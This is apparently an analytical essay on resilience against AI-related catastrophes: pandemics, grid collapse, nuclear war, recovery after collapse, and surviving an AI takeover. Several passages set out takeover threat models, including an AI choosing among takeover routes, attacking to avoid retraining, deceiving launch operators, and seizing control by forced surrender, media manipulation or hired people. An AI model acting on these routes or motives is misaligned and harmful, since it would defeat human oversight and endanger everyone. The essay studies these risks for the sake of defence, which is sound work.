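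Computer security offers some evidence that this can work. Automated tools have long been far better than unaided people at finding software flaws, and anyone could download them. Defenders used them too, often with better access to the systems they were testing, and software became safer. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that earlier transitions were painful. When attacks began to spread across the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. A few bad years are tolerable when attackers can only knock websites offline, but they might not be tolerable if attackers could release a pathogen.

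An AI that can choose among several routes to takeover is harder to stop. Suppose it has three, with chances of success of 60%, 50% and 10% (invented figures). Blocking the best route only lowers the AI's chance from 60% to 50%, because it can take the next one. Blocking the best two lowers it to 10%. Most of the benefit comes when defenders have blocked nearly every good route. Buterin admits that his biological defences do not cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of life's usual molecules). He thinks neither would allow a sudden, clean victory and that people could find defences against both, but he doesn't work out what they would be.

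Closing routes therefore works most reliably against criminals and terrorists, who usually have few options, and less reliably against a capable AI that can search for a route everyone overlooked.

### Slowing an attack down

A defence that fails to stop an attack can still give people more time to respond. Imagine a disease in which each case infects three others and each round of infection takes five days. A single case would lead to a million new cases per round after about 63 days. If cleaner air halved the number each case infects to 1.5, reaching that point would take about 170 days. The outbreak would still be growing, but people would have more than three extra months to develop a treatment or impose quarantines, which could lower g, the chance that a catastrophe becomes global.

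The extra time is useful only if people know that something is wrong. The pathogen in *AI 2027* spreads without harming anyone until the AI triggers it, so air filters alone would only slow an epidemic that nobody had noticed. Monitoring for unfamiliar viruses matters more than filters against such a weapon, because without it nobody would start responding.

Much of modern infrastructure already leaves people little time to respond when something goes wrong. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) draws on Charles Perrow's argument in *Normal Accidents* that when the parts of a complex system depend closely on each other, people may have too little slack to understand an error, let alone correct it. Fast-acting AI agents would make this worse. Jackson is mainly concerned with accidents well short of a national catastrophe, but slack would also help against a deliberate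 attack. A water company whose staff can run the pumps by hand has more time to remove an intruder from its computers.

The value of delaying an AI takeover depends on what people still control. An extra month could be decisive if they can use it to cut the power to the AI's data centres, but if they can no longer do that, the AI may benefit more from the month than they do.

### Making an attempt a bad bet

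Buterin argues that defences could deter an AI from attacking even if they weren't good enough to defeat it. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so it might not attack if there were a high chance of even partial failure.

Suppose an AI values complete victory at 1, a failed attempt at 0, and carrying on peacefully at s, which is between 0 and 1. If an attack would succeed with probability q, its expected value to the AI is q, so the AI does better by attacking only when q is greater than s. If better defences reduce q from 0.9 to 0.6, an AI with s = 0.7 would no longer attack, but an AI with s = 0.2, perhaps because its developers are about to retrain it, still would.

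Defences can thus deter an AI without being strong enough to defeat it reliably. But they deter it only if peace offers it something worth keeping and it judges its chances of winning correctly. An AI that overestimates its chances would attack anyway, though good defences would make it more likely to fail. A failed attack would give people the clear warning that Yudkowsky and Soares think they are unlikely to get.

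Deterrence may also only postpone an attack. If the AI gains power faster than people strengthen their defences, it will attack later with better odds.

Buterin's example has another difficulty. An AI that already holds power may have the most to lose by attacking people, but deterring it from killing them doesn't remove it from power. To lower the risk of lock-in as well as extinction, deterrence must work earlier, when the AI would be attacking to gain power and people could still refuse to give it power.

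### Making governments less afraid of coming second

Governments increase AI risk when they fear that a rival will get powerful AI first. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has a reason to press on despite warning signs because China is a few months behind. A government that expected to remain secure after losing the race would have less reason to skip safety checks or attack its rival's data centres.

Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* develops this idea in response to "mutual assured AI malfunction", a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They propose that states deter each other from bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. Mazarr thinks the threat is hard to believe and likely to start a war by mistake, since nobody could tell exactly when a rival was about to achieve dominance. He would have the United States and China promise not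 to attack each other's AI projects. He would also protect the American AI industry by dispersing and hardening its facilities, and prepare the wider society with stronger cybersecurity and plans for operating when systems fail.

He compares the result to the Cold War, when each side knew the other could retaliate after a first strike and so had little to gain from striking. Jackson adds an economic reason not to panic. Countries that adopt AI later but suffer fewer accidents could gain more on net than those that reached advanced AI first.

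Both arguments assume that advanced AI won't give the winner immediate control over everyone else. Mazarr expects it to arrive through many small steps and advance unevenly across fields, and he points to reports that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual. He acknowledges that one dramatic breakthrough, or the belief that one was coming, could bring back the temptation to strike. Jackson's scenarios are hypothetical and leave out futures in which AI kills everyone.

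Hardening can also backfire. Data centres that rivals can't sabotage are harder to shut down from outside if the AI in them escapes control, which is one of the dangers that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted sabotage to address. Mazarr's strategy also includes continued investment to keep the United States from falling decisively behind, which China might reasonably see as racing. Securing hospitals and power grids doesn't make AI harder to shut down, so it is a safer way to reduce fear than fortifying AI projects.

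### The doomed rock climber

Protection might make the eventual disaster worse. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne illustrate this in *AI Safety* with a rock climber who you are certain will fall. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks you for chalk. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall, so if you give it to her, she could die instead of breaking a few bones.

Their argument about AI has four premises:

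1. A serious AI failure will happen at some point. They suggest defining this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures increase the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

Together these premises imply that people shouldn't provide AI safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and challenge anyone who dislikes the conclusion to say which premise is false.

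An optimist can reject the first premise and expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety always depends on fallible people and equipment, and that near-perfect safety requires increasingly precise control, while doing damage doesn't require such precision. Even if safety kept pace with danger on average, it would sometimes fall behind by chance, and later lapses would involve more powerful AI.

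Others object that the argument looks only at the first failure, and that people might learn from it. Cappelen and colleagues reply that their reasoning applies again to each later failure. Another objection is that AI's benefits might outweigh its harms, but they find the benefits too uncertain to rely on. A third is that the worst disaster might be coming anyway, in which case preventing smaller ones still saves lives. They deny that this disaster is certain, and suggest that safer AI in the meantime might bring it about sooner.

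The reply closest to resilience is mitigation, which means assuming the climber will fall and putting something soft underneath her. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that this would help much against a final AI catastrophe, because repairing damage is usually harder than preventing it and nobody can bring back the dead. They add that mitigation could delay some failures, and the AI that eventually fails may then be far more powerful. But they don't object to ordinary mitigation, such as developing an antiviral against a known threat. They also say that handles fixed to the rock could be a great idea, because the climber could use them both to avoid falling and to slow a fall.

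The objection does apply to resilience, partly because of how Cappelen and colleagues define failure. If good hospitals keep the death toll of an AI-caused disaster at 500, it no longer counts as a failure, and the first event to kill 10,000 people will probably involve a more powerful AI. Whether people end up worse off depends on how much the defences reduce the damage and how long they delay the failure. If the potential damage doubles every year and defences cut it by three-quarters, a first serious failure delayed by one year does half the damage it would have done without them. A two-year delay leaves the damage unchanged, and a three-year delay doubles it. Cappelen and colleagues give no reason to think that the longer delays are typical, and measures that work like the handles may reduce damage at every level of AI power.

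The argument counts more against measures that only make small failures easier to bear. If a society recovers so smoothly from AI-caused disasters that nobody changes how they build AI, it may miss a warning it needed.

### Could resilience make people complacent?

A related worry is that people who believe society can absorb whatever AI does may put less effort into prevention. Cappelen and colleagues suggest this could happen if AI that seems safe attracts more funding, which would speed up work on dangerous systems, but they give no data.

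The policy debate already includes one example of resilience competing with prevention. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting AI companies is harder to justify when a less restrictive alternative, such as investing in resilience, is available. They use this to argue against broad licensing of AI models and restrictions on open ones. They think little would be lost by forgoing these measures, because open models are only months behind the best closed ones and restrictions could not add much more delay than that. Someone who thinks those months could prevent a takeover should count losing them as a drawback of the argument for resilience.

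Other supporters want both resilience and measures aimed at AI itself. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to controls on models. Buterin still favours slowing down superintelligent AI, perhaps through a treaty on the most advanced hardware, and continuing research on making AI systems behave well. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support transparency rules. The conflict is mainly about who should have access to powerful AI, and it need not involve measures such as cleaner air or backup power.

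People can also put too much trust in prevention. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that relying on limits to access draws attention away from other defences, so a leaked model or a cheaper way of training one could do more damage. In 2026 they also found American resilience policy underwhelming. Their example of recent progress was a letter from members of Congress urging better coordination on cyber risks. Because resilience measures hardly exist yet, they are unlikely to have made many people complacent, though promises of them might.

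Road safety is a rough comparison. According to AI Resilience's *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Seatbelts, airbags, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving all helped. If safer roads encouraged people to drive more, the extra driving did not cancel the gain. But a car crash can kill only a limited number of people, while a single uncontrolled AI could do more harm than decades of successful adaptation had prevented. Even a small loss of caution might therefore matter.

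Untested defences are the most likely to mislead people, because a plan for restarting the power grid can reassure a minister even if it wouldn't work. Measuring results, the last step in Bernardi and colleagues' cycle, would help, especially if the testers try to break through the defences.

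## Disasters caused with AI that people could recover from

AI could increase the likelihood or severity of an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war, or a long failure of electricity and industry after a cyberattack. After any of these disasters, no AI would be working against the survivors. People would still be in charge of the power grid, which they must be to restart it.

*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) describes three routes from AI to global catastrophe. AI can make war more destructive or help a crisis escalate. It can advance sciences such as biology faster than people learn to govern them. Or it can escape human control, the route the paper links most directly to extinction. In the first two cases, people mostly remain in charge, so ordinary preparations have several chances to work.

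| Disaster | Lowers c (it starts) | Lowers g (it becomes global) | Lowers e (it becomes permanent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Early detection, protective equipment, cleaner air | Staffed shelters |
| Loss of electricity and industry | Patching or disconnecting control systems | Running equipment by hand, restarting grids | Hand tools, local fuel, printed manuals |
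| Nuclear war | Keeping people in charge of launch decisions | Direct lines between leaders once fighting starts | Food production that needs no sunlight |

### Engineered pandemics

In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) imagines a doomsday cult member asking a superhuman AI for a virus that spreads like measles, kills like Ebola and evades vaccines. Nobody knows whether such a virus could exist, but Nielsen thinks there is a considerable chance, because each of these properties already exists in some virus. Developers can train an AI to refuse such requests, but the biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful with pandemic agents.

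The cultist has a real precedent. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, ran chemical and biological weapons programmes to bring about the apocalypse. One historian writes that police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people, yet the cult's attacks killed only dozens. Nielsen worries that AI would give such groups the competence they have lacked.

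The objection Nielsen rates highest is that society would stop the cultist in other ways, by controlling synthesis equipment, screening genetic sequences, and using police, intelligence agencies and its own AI, all of which lower c. He expects this approach to work well in the short term, but doubts that institutions could adapt if AI's abilities jumped suddenly.

If a pathogen gets out, the best defence depends on how it spreads. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports two scenarios from Gopal and colleagues. In a "wildfire" pandemic, disease disrupts food, water, power and law enforcement until society breaks down. In a "stealth" pandemic, an agent with a long incubation period reaches most of humanity before anyone falls ill.

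Protective equipment matters most in a wildfire pandemic. Power station staff and lorry drivers have to keep working for everyone else to survive, and they may stay at home if they have no reliable mask. A stockpile for these workers would need to be ready beforehand, because factories would be short of staff too. A well-fitted respirator probably protects its wearer, but no country has tried to run essential services through a pandemic that kills half of those it infects.

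Stockpiled masks would be useless early in a stealth pandemic, because nobody would know to wear them. The outbreak would first have to be detected, for example by sequencing genetic material from sewage and looking for unfamiliar sequences that become more common. Cleaner indoor air would allow more time for detection by slowing the spread.

Humanity would fail to recover from a pandemic only if it killed nearly everyone or left too few people to rebuild. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that epidemics carried by European colonists killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas, which still left survivors. He knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction. Snyder-Beattie and Millett consider extinction from engineered agents extremely unlikely but possible, while the philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk over the coming century as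 high as 1 in 30, and there is no data that could show which view is right.

Staffed shelters are meant for this last stage. Beckstead was doubtful about them, but he thought an engineered pandemic was one of the few disasters in which the people inside might be the only survivors. If a shelter is empty until the alarm, it would probably admit people already infected with a stealth pathogen. The occupants would have to be inside before the release, and each new crew would have to quarantine for longer than an infection takes to become apparent.

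Buterin's defences do not cover mirror life, and one form of it, mirror bacteria, would be harder to wait out in a shelter. These bacteria are still hypothetical, but in 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work towards making them. The group thinks the bacteria would probably evade predators and the immune systems of people, animals and plants. People leaving a shelter might find them established in the soil and in their crops. A shelter would help only if its occupants could live there indefinitely or develop a countermeasure.

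### How much does AI help a novice in the laboratory?

The best public evidence on one part of c, whether AI lets untrained people do the laboratory work, is less alarming than Nielsen's scenario. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet plus the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone.

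The tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to work out which materials to use. The main measure was how many completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), which was not a significant difference.

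The other results weakly suggest that AI was useful. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks after the fact, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

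A null result from so few successes is weak evidence of no effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial's models also date from mid-2025, though they ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The newest, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were added only in the last weeks of the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that a frontier model could do. They note that newer specialised systems make fewer errors in analysing sequences, a task the trial's models often failed. They also suggest that trained biologists may gain more from AI than novices, because they can recognise a wrong answer.

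The trial did not include obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory. An attacker would have to do both, and screening and equipment controls apply to those steps. These measures would still be valuable even if a later trial found that AI helps novices a great deal.

### Long failure of electricity and industry

A cyberattack becomes a global catastrophe only if many power grids fail together and stay down. AI could contribute by finding flaws in control systems faster than operators patch them, or by letting a small group attack hundreds of utilities at once. Water treatment, fuel pumps and refrigeration would then fail within hours or days.

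Running equipment by hand can stop a disaster early. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers went to the substations, worked the switches by hand and restored power within hours. This is encouraging, but the outage was small, and the recovery depended on equipment that still had manual controls and staff who knew how to use them.

Most power stations need outside electricity to start up, so after a complete blackout operators begin with the few that can start alone, including many hydroelectric plants, and use them to power the others. During this process, called a "black start", operators reconnect stations and customers in small steps, keeping supply and demand balanced, and they need telephones or radios that work without the grid. A black start remains possible after an attack that only switches equipment off, but may not be if the attack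 wrecks large transformers, because manufacturers build these to order, which can take a year or more. An attacker who keeps access to the control systems could also undo each restart, so operators have to remove the intruder or disconnect the computers first.

If industry stopped for months across much of the world, the main danger would be hunger, because modern farms depend on diesel, fertiliser and pesticides from factories. Much of the research on feeding people through such disasters comes from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit that the engineer David Denkenberger co-founded. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of how well different regions could cope, reports that places which use few of these inputs are expected to maintain their current food production. That would favour many of the world's smallholder farmers over the mechanised farms of richer countries.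 The review also mentions wood as a local fuel, and stockpiles of critical industrial goods for people to use until they find substitutes.

*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* estimates how far crop yields would fall, assuming that people could make and distribute hand tools, animal-drawn equipment and devices that turn wood into fuel gas. Without these, yields would fall further. The study leaves how quickly people could produce them to future research, along with backup communications and foods such as seaweed and leaf protein. The literature therefore identifies sensible measures, but it has not established that anyone could carry them out quickly enough after the power failed.

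### A nuclear war that AI helps to start

AI could contribute to an unintended nuclear war. A faulty warning system might report an attack that isn't happening, or commanders might feel forced to hand decisions to machines because their opponents' machines are faster. Rules that keep people in charge of launch decisions lower c but don't remove the risk, since people can also trust a false alarm.

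Most deaths in a nuclear war might come from famine rather than the explosions, because smoke from burning cities could rise into the upper atmosphere and block sunlight for years. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh's review, Xia and colleagues estimate that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States. Reisner and colleagues expect less soot to form and spread, and therefore milder effects. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly but would badly weaken the world's ability to deal with other threats.

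Producing food without sunlight would address the famine. One option is to grow bacteria on natural gas and process them into edible protein. *Methane Single Cell Protein* estimates that factories doing this could meet the world's protein needs within 2.5 to 4.5 years, with the protein expected to sell at a retail price of US$3 to US$5 per dry kilogram. Much of the gas could come from wells where companies now burn it off or pump it back underground.

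The difficulty would be keeping people alive through those years on food stocks and whatever crops still grow. People would need more than protein, and *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* examines how to put together a balanced diet from such foods.

The plan also needs working factories. Gas-fed protein can be produced without sunlight, but it requires industry. If industry were lost, people could turn to hand tools and smallholder farming, but they would need sunlight to grow crops. A large nuclear war could leave the countries that fought it without either. Countries far from the fighting might keep their factories, so feeding the countries that fought would depend largely on whether these others could produce a surplus and would agree to share it.

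### Would the survivors rebuild?

Past recoveries from disasters are somewhat reassuring, but none is a close precedent. A Happier World, a video series that summarises a chapter on collapse by the philosopher William MacAskill, notes that the Black Death killed between a quarter and half of all Europeans without doing lasting harm to Europe's development. Hiroshima's water pumps were working within days of the atomic bomb, and its population returned to its previous size within a decade. But Hiroshima could get help from the rest of Japan, and no disaster on record has killed more than 20% of the world's population.

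Luisa Rodriguez, in research that the Forethought Foundation paid for, asked whether a worse disaster would lead to extinction within about a generation. She worked through three cases:

- **Half of all people die, with no damage to infrastructure or climate.** Extinction is "exceedingly unlikely". Several billion survivors could live at first on food already in shops and stores.
- **90% die, with severe damage and a nuclear winter.** Extinction is "very unlikely". Some 800 million people would survive the initial disaster, and many could live on stocks, fishing and adapted farming.
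- **99.99% die, with extensive damage and a temporary change in climate.** Extinction is "fairly unlikely", though Rodriguez is less sure. About 800,000 people would be left.

She puts the point at which extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

Much of Rodriguez's confidence comes from survivors living in many separate groups. Suppose 8 million people are left in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, each still facing a 99% chance, the chance that all die out rises to 45%, but Rodriguez finds it hard to believe that a group that large would be so likely to die out.

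It is reasonable to assume that each group's survival is independent of the others' when the threats are droughts and local wars. That assumption was wrong for refuges under attack by a hostile AI, and it may be wrong for an engineered pathogen that stays in the environment, because every group would then face the same threat. Rodriguez also worries that fear of infection might keep groups apart until each was too small to survive.

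Surviving a disaster is easier than rebuilding after it. In a separate draft, Rodriguez considers whether people reduced to hunting and gathering could regain modern technology. She expects farming to return, because it arose independently in several places once the climate settled after the last ice age. But the industrial revolution happened only once, and historians disagree about how much it depended on luck.

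Survivors could learn from books that the first industrialists didn't have. The world has some 2.6 million libraries, about 80,000 of them in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. But people can lose a skill even when examples of it survive. Europeans mostly stopped building in concrete after the Romans and did not recover the method until 1824, though they still had the Pantheon to study. Rodriguez hopes that books would prevent similar losses, but acknowledges that much practical skill in medicine and science is hard to learn from them.

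Fuel seems to be less of an obstacle than people often assume, at least for one recovery. A single American surface mine produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018, twice Britain's entire output in 1850, and miners can reach that coal without advanced technology. MacAskill still thinks fuel matters, and puts the chance of recovering from such a collapse at 95% or more with present resources, but below 90% if people have used up the easily accessible fossil fuels.

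Rodriguez's draft estimates that recovery would take between 100 and 33,000 years and have a 97% to 99.99% chance of succeeding. She has since warned that parts of the draft are probably wrong and that permanent stagnation is more likely than she then thought, mainly because extreme warming could make farming much harder for millennia. Her calculation also compares the recovery time with the rate at which natural disasters would drive humanity extinct. This method assumes that people will industrialise if they survive long enough, so it leaves out the possibility that a society survives for a million years as farmers.

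Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse*, also thinks humanity would probably recover, but he doesn't rule out failure. In a comment below A Happier World's summary, he says the more important question is which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world, since they might be much worse for later progress than today's.

### A rebuilt civilisation would face AI again

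Most research on collapse covers recovery only up to the return of industry. But a society that regains industry can eventually build computers and AI, and if AI threatens us, it will presumably threaten that society too. The value of recovery therefore depends on the chance of rebuilding multiplied by the chance of surviving what follows.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that today's civilisation has an 80% chance of developing AI without an existential catastrophe, and that the survivors of a collapse would have a 90% chance of rebuilding. How much the collapse adds to existential risk then depends on how the rebuilt society would fare with AI.

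| Rebuilt society's chance of getting through AI | Overall chance after a collapse | Change from today's 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 54% | Falls by about a third |
| 80% | 72% | Falls by a tenth |
| 90% | 81% | Rises slightly |

In the middle row, raising the chance of rebuilding from 90% to 95% would add 4 percentage points to the overall chance, and raising the rebuilt society's chance with AI from 80% to 85% would add 4.5. Survivors' knowledge of AI could therefore matter as much as their ability to smelt iron.

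Someone who thinks that either civilisation has only a 10% chance with AI will value recovery much less. The same improvement in rebuilding would add half a percentage point, because most rebuilt societies would go on to fail. The bottom row also implies, more strangely, that a collapse might improve humanity's long-term prospects. That is a poor reason to care less about preventing one, because it leaves out the billions of people who would die and relies on a guess about a society nobody has seen.

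*Fruit picking as an existential risk* argues that a second attempt at civilisation would probably go worse. It assumes that a civilisation able to destroy itself faces the same risk of doing so each year until it spreads to other stars. If the annual risk is a and the dangerous period lasts N years, the chance of surviving it is (1 − a)ᴺ. If the risk is 0.1% a year and the period lasts 120 years, 80 of which have passed since the first atomic bombs, our chance of surviving the remaining 40 is 0.999⁴⁰, or 96%.

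A rebuilt society would have to start the 120 years again, which alone would lower its chance to 89%. It would also have fewer resources, because people have already mined the richest ores and burned the fuels that were easiest to extract. The essay estimates that much of the metal ever refined could corrode into scattered particles within about 500 years. If scarcity made progress four times slower, the dangerous period would last 480 years and the chance would fall to 62%. If progress were sixteen times slower, the chance would be 15%, and a collapse would be about 84% as bad as extinction, even if rebuilding were certain.

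Rodriguez and the researcher Carl Shulman have suggested that scrap metal and other leftovers might let a later civilisation develop as easily as ours did. The essay replies that these would mainly help a society that rebuilt within a few centuries. Its conclusion depends heavily on the size of the slowdown, which it concedes is hard to estimate even to within orders of magnitude.

Assuming a constant annual risk also makes more sense for nuclear war than for AI. If progress slows, every extra decade brings another chance of war or an engineered plague. But the danger from AI may depend more on how well people understand a system when they first build it than on how many years they take to build it. A society short of energy and computer chips would have to advance slowly, and could spend longer studying each generation of AI before building the next.

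Survivors might also remember that AI helped cause the disaster and treat it with more caution. They might inherit decades of research on how AI systems fail, if someone had stored it in a form they could read.

On the other hand, a harsh recovery could reward conquest and secrecy, and rulers with worse values might choose an AI's goals. Survivors might also find working computers and copies of old models before they had institutions able to control them. The memory of the disaster could fade over centuries, or the people who remembered it might blame something other than AI. And if aligning a superhuman AI is very hard, a second civilisation would face the same technical problem and might do no better at solving it.

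In *Update on civilizational collapse research*, Ladish (2020) treats the level of risk in a recovered civilisation as uncertain, and suggests that work to improve such a civilisation may compete with work on the present one. He expects efforts by states to help recovery more than archives of information would. That seems right for restarting industry, but archives may matter more for AI, since a clear account of what went wrong is easy to store and its readers might not need it for centuries.

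The fruit-picking essay accepts that its argument is irrelevant if superhuman AI arrives within about a decade and either causes extinction or solves every other problem. Recovery would still be important if AI caused society to collapse without causing extinction, for example by triggering a nuclear launch or shutting down communications.

### What evidence would change the picture

Experiments could reduce some of the uncertainty. A larger version of Hong and colleagues' trial, with current models and participants who have to set up the work themselves, would better show how far AI lowers the barrier to biological weapons. A region could disconnect its control systems for a week to test whether staff can run the water and power by hand. ALLFED's estimates would be more convincing if a company built a gas-fed protein plant at emergency speed, or if a district's farmers got through a season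 without diesel or bought fertiliser. Failures in these trials would raise estimates of g and of the death toll, but would not by themselves show that a collapse could be permanent.

Evidence that a disaster would be permanent would have to show a threat that reaches every group of survivors and doesn't fade. It could come from laboratory findings that mirror bacteria could live in ordinary soil and infect staple crops, or from climate models in which warming makes farming impossible almost everywhere for thousands of years. Better measurements of soot from large urban fires could narrow the dispute about nuclear winter. But even in the worst published estimate, billions of people survive, so a nuclear war would probably have to combine with something else for the disaster to be permanent.

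If small groups could rebuild industry from books and scrap, that would be evidence that an industrial collapse caused with AI need not be permanent. In the 1980s, a machinist made an entire metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap metal, and others have since repeated it. No group of untrained people, unable to order parts, has done the same for fertiliser, medicines and electronics together.

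## Whether people could survive an AI takeover and regain control

Survivors of an AI takeover would have to take back control before they could rebuild, whereas survivors of a war or a pandemic could start as soon as conditions allowed. Recovery therefore requires enough survivors and a way to remove or defeat the AI.

The chance of recovering from an AI takeover is the chance that enough people survive, multiplied by the chance that they then remove the AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that enough people would survive 90% of takeovers and would remove the AI in 5% of those cases, so that they recover from 4.5% of takeovers overall. Guaranteeing survival would raise this only to 5%, while doubling the chance of removal would raise it to 9%. Anyone who expects enough people to survive therefore has more reason to work on removal than on shelters.

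### Could an AI kill everyone?

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation report from May 2025, examines whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist who proposed the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then looked for a counterexample in nuclear war, engineered disease and climate change. A collapse of civilisation that left survivors did not count as extinction.

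Nuclear weapons came closest to confirming the hypothesis. Nine countries together hold more than 12,000 warheads. Even if an AI launched them all, the explosions could not reach everyone and the fallout could not cover all usable farmland. Fires in the places with the most fuel would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. The RAND report considered three ways an AI might cause a launch, summarised in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). A government could give the AI a role in launch decisions, the AI could deceive the people who make them, or it could take control of the weapons without permission. The report found no plausible way for any of these to end in extinction.

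Disease was harder to dismiss as an extinction threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, as in Rodriguez's harshest case, but they would be thinly scattered, with about 100 left in a city of a million. Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, a lower minimum than Rodriguez's.

However, the 800,000 figure assumes a single pathogen. Vermeer's team concluded that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with close to 100% lethality. If three diseases each killed 99% of those they infected, and surviving one gave no protection against the next, about 8,000 people would be left. The AI would still have to reach communities that had cut themselves off once they saw what was happening. According to report excerpts quoted in The Sociable, the team could neither determine whether this was a likely route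 to extinction nor rule it out.

The climate scenario gave the clearest counterexample. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, could leave nowhere on Earth fit to live, whereas ordinary carbon emissions would leave somewhere habitable, if only near the poles. The report calls this a true extinction threat but says it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it. People would have a chance to notice, since an AI would have to run chemical factories on a very large scale and hide both their purpose and their effects. Monitoring the atmosphere for such gases would therefore do more good than a shelter, which would have to protect its occupants for centuries.

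An attacker could combine methods. According to the report, a less lethal pathogen might be enough if it were followed by nuclear strikes on the remaining population centres, and a small surviving population that was large enough to recover could still die out in the next natural disaster.

In all three scenarios, Vermeer's team found that an AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction;
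- control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help it, and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

Whether AI still depends on human workers may matter most for recovery. Today's AI systems need power stations, networks and repair crews. According to the RAND report, the infrastructure AI now relies on would almost certainly shut down if a pandemic killed enough people. An AI that understood this would have a reason to keep people alive until robots could replace them. Before that point, an AI that took over would still depend on workers who could, at least in principle, refuse to work.

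### Control first, deaths later

A month after the RAND report, the Existential Risk Observatory published a rebuttal, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objects that an advanced AI would not be limited to three methods chosen by people less intelligent than it is. More importantly, it objects that conquerors seldom win by killing everyone. In 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about one of every 8,000 people in a country of 9 million. An AI that had gained control by forcing a surrender could then cause extinction by any means, over any period.

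According to the rebuttal, an AI also might not need much force. It could use the media to shape what people believe, or steal money and hire people to do what it could not do itself.

One reader defended RAND in a comment below the rebuttal, writing that it had deliberately limited its study to techniques that could cause extinction and that critics should describe a strategy it had missed. He agreed that RAND probably overestimated how much robots would need to improve for an AI to spread a pathogen, since existing drones might be enough. The reply was that whoever controls a population can order one part of it to kill another, as past genocides show, and that an AI in permanent control would have billions of years to finish the killing.

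The reader is right about the question RAND asked. RAND's study gives reasons to think an AI would struggle to kill everyone while people were still free to resist, and the rebuttal doesn't name a quick method the study overlooked. But the rebuttal is right that this tells us little about existential risk. If an AI can take power while killing relatively few people, most people will be alive when its rule begins, and whether they stay alive will depend on the AI's goals.

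The Dutch example also shows why survival might not be enough to regain control. The Netherlands regained its freedom five years later because armies arrived from outside. People under an AI that ruled the whole world could not expect such help.

RAND researchers disagree about how much human resilience would protect people from AI. The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet* reports on a panel at which two of them, Jonathan Welburn and Nidhi Kalra, doubted that AI currently posed an irreversible threat. Kalra pointed to humanity's long record of overcoming difficulties. Two others, Benjamin Boudreaux and Jeff Alstott, thought that AI did threaten humanity's future and noted that it could do so without causing extinction. Humanity's record gives some reason to expect people to survive famines and plagues, but it includes no case of people overthrowing a ruler more capable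 than they were at nearly everything.

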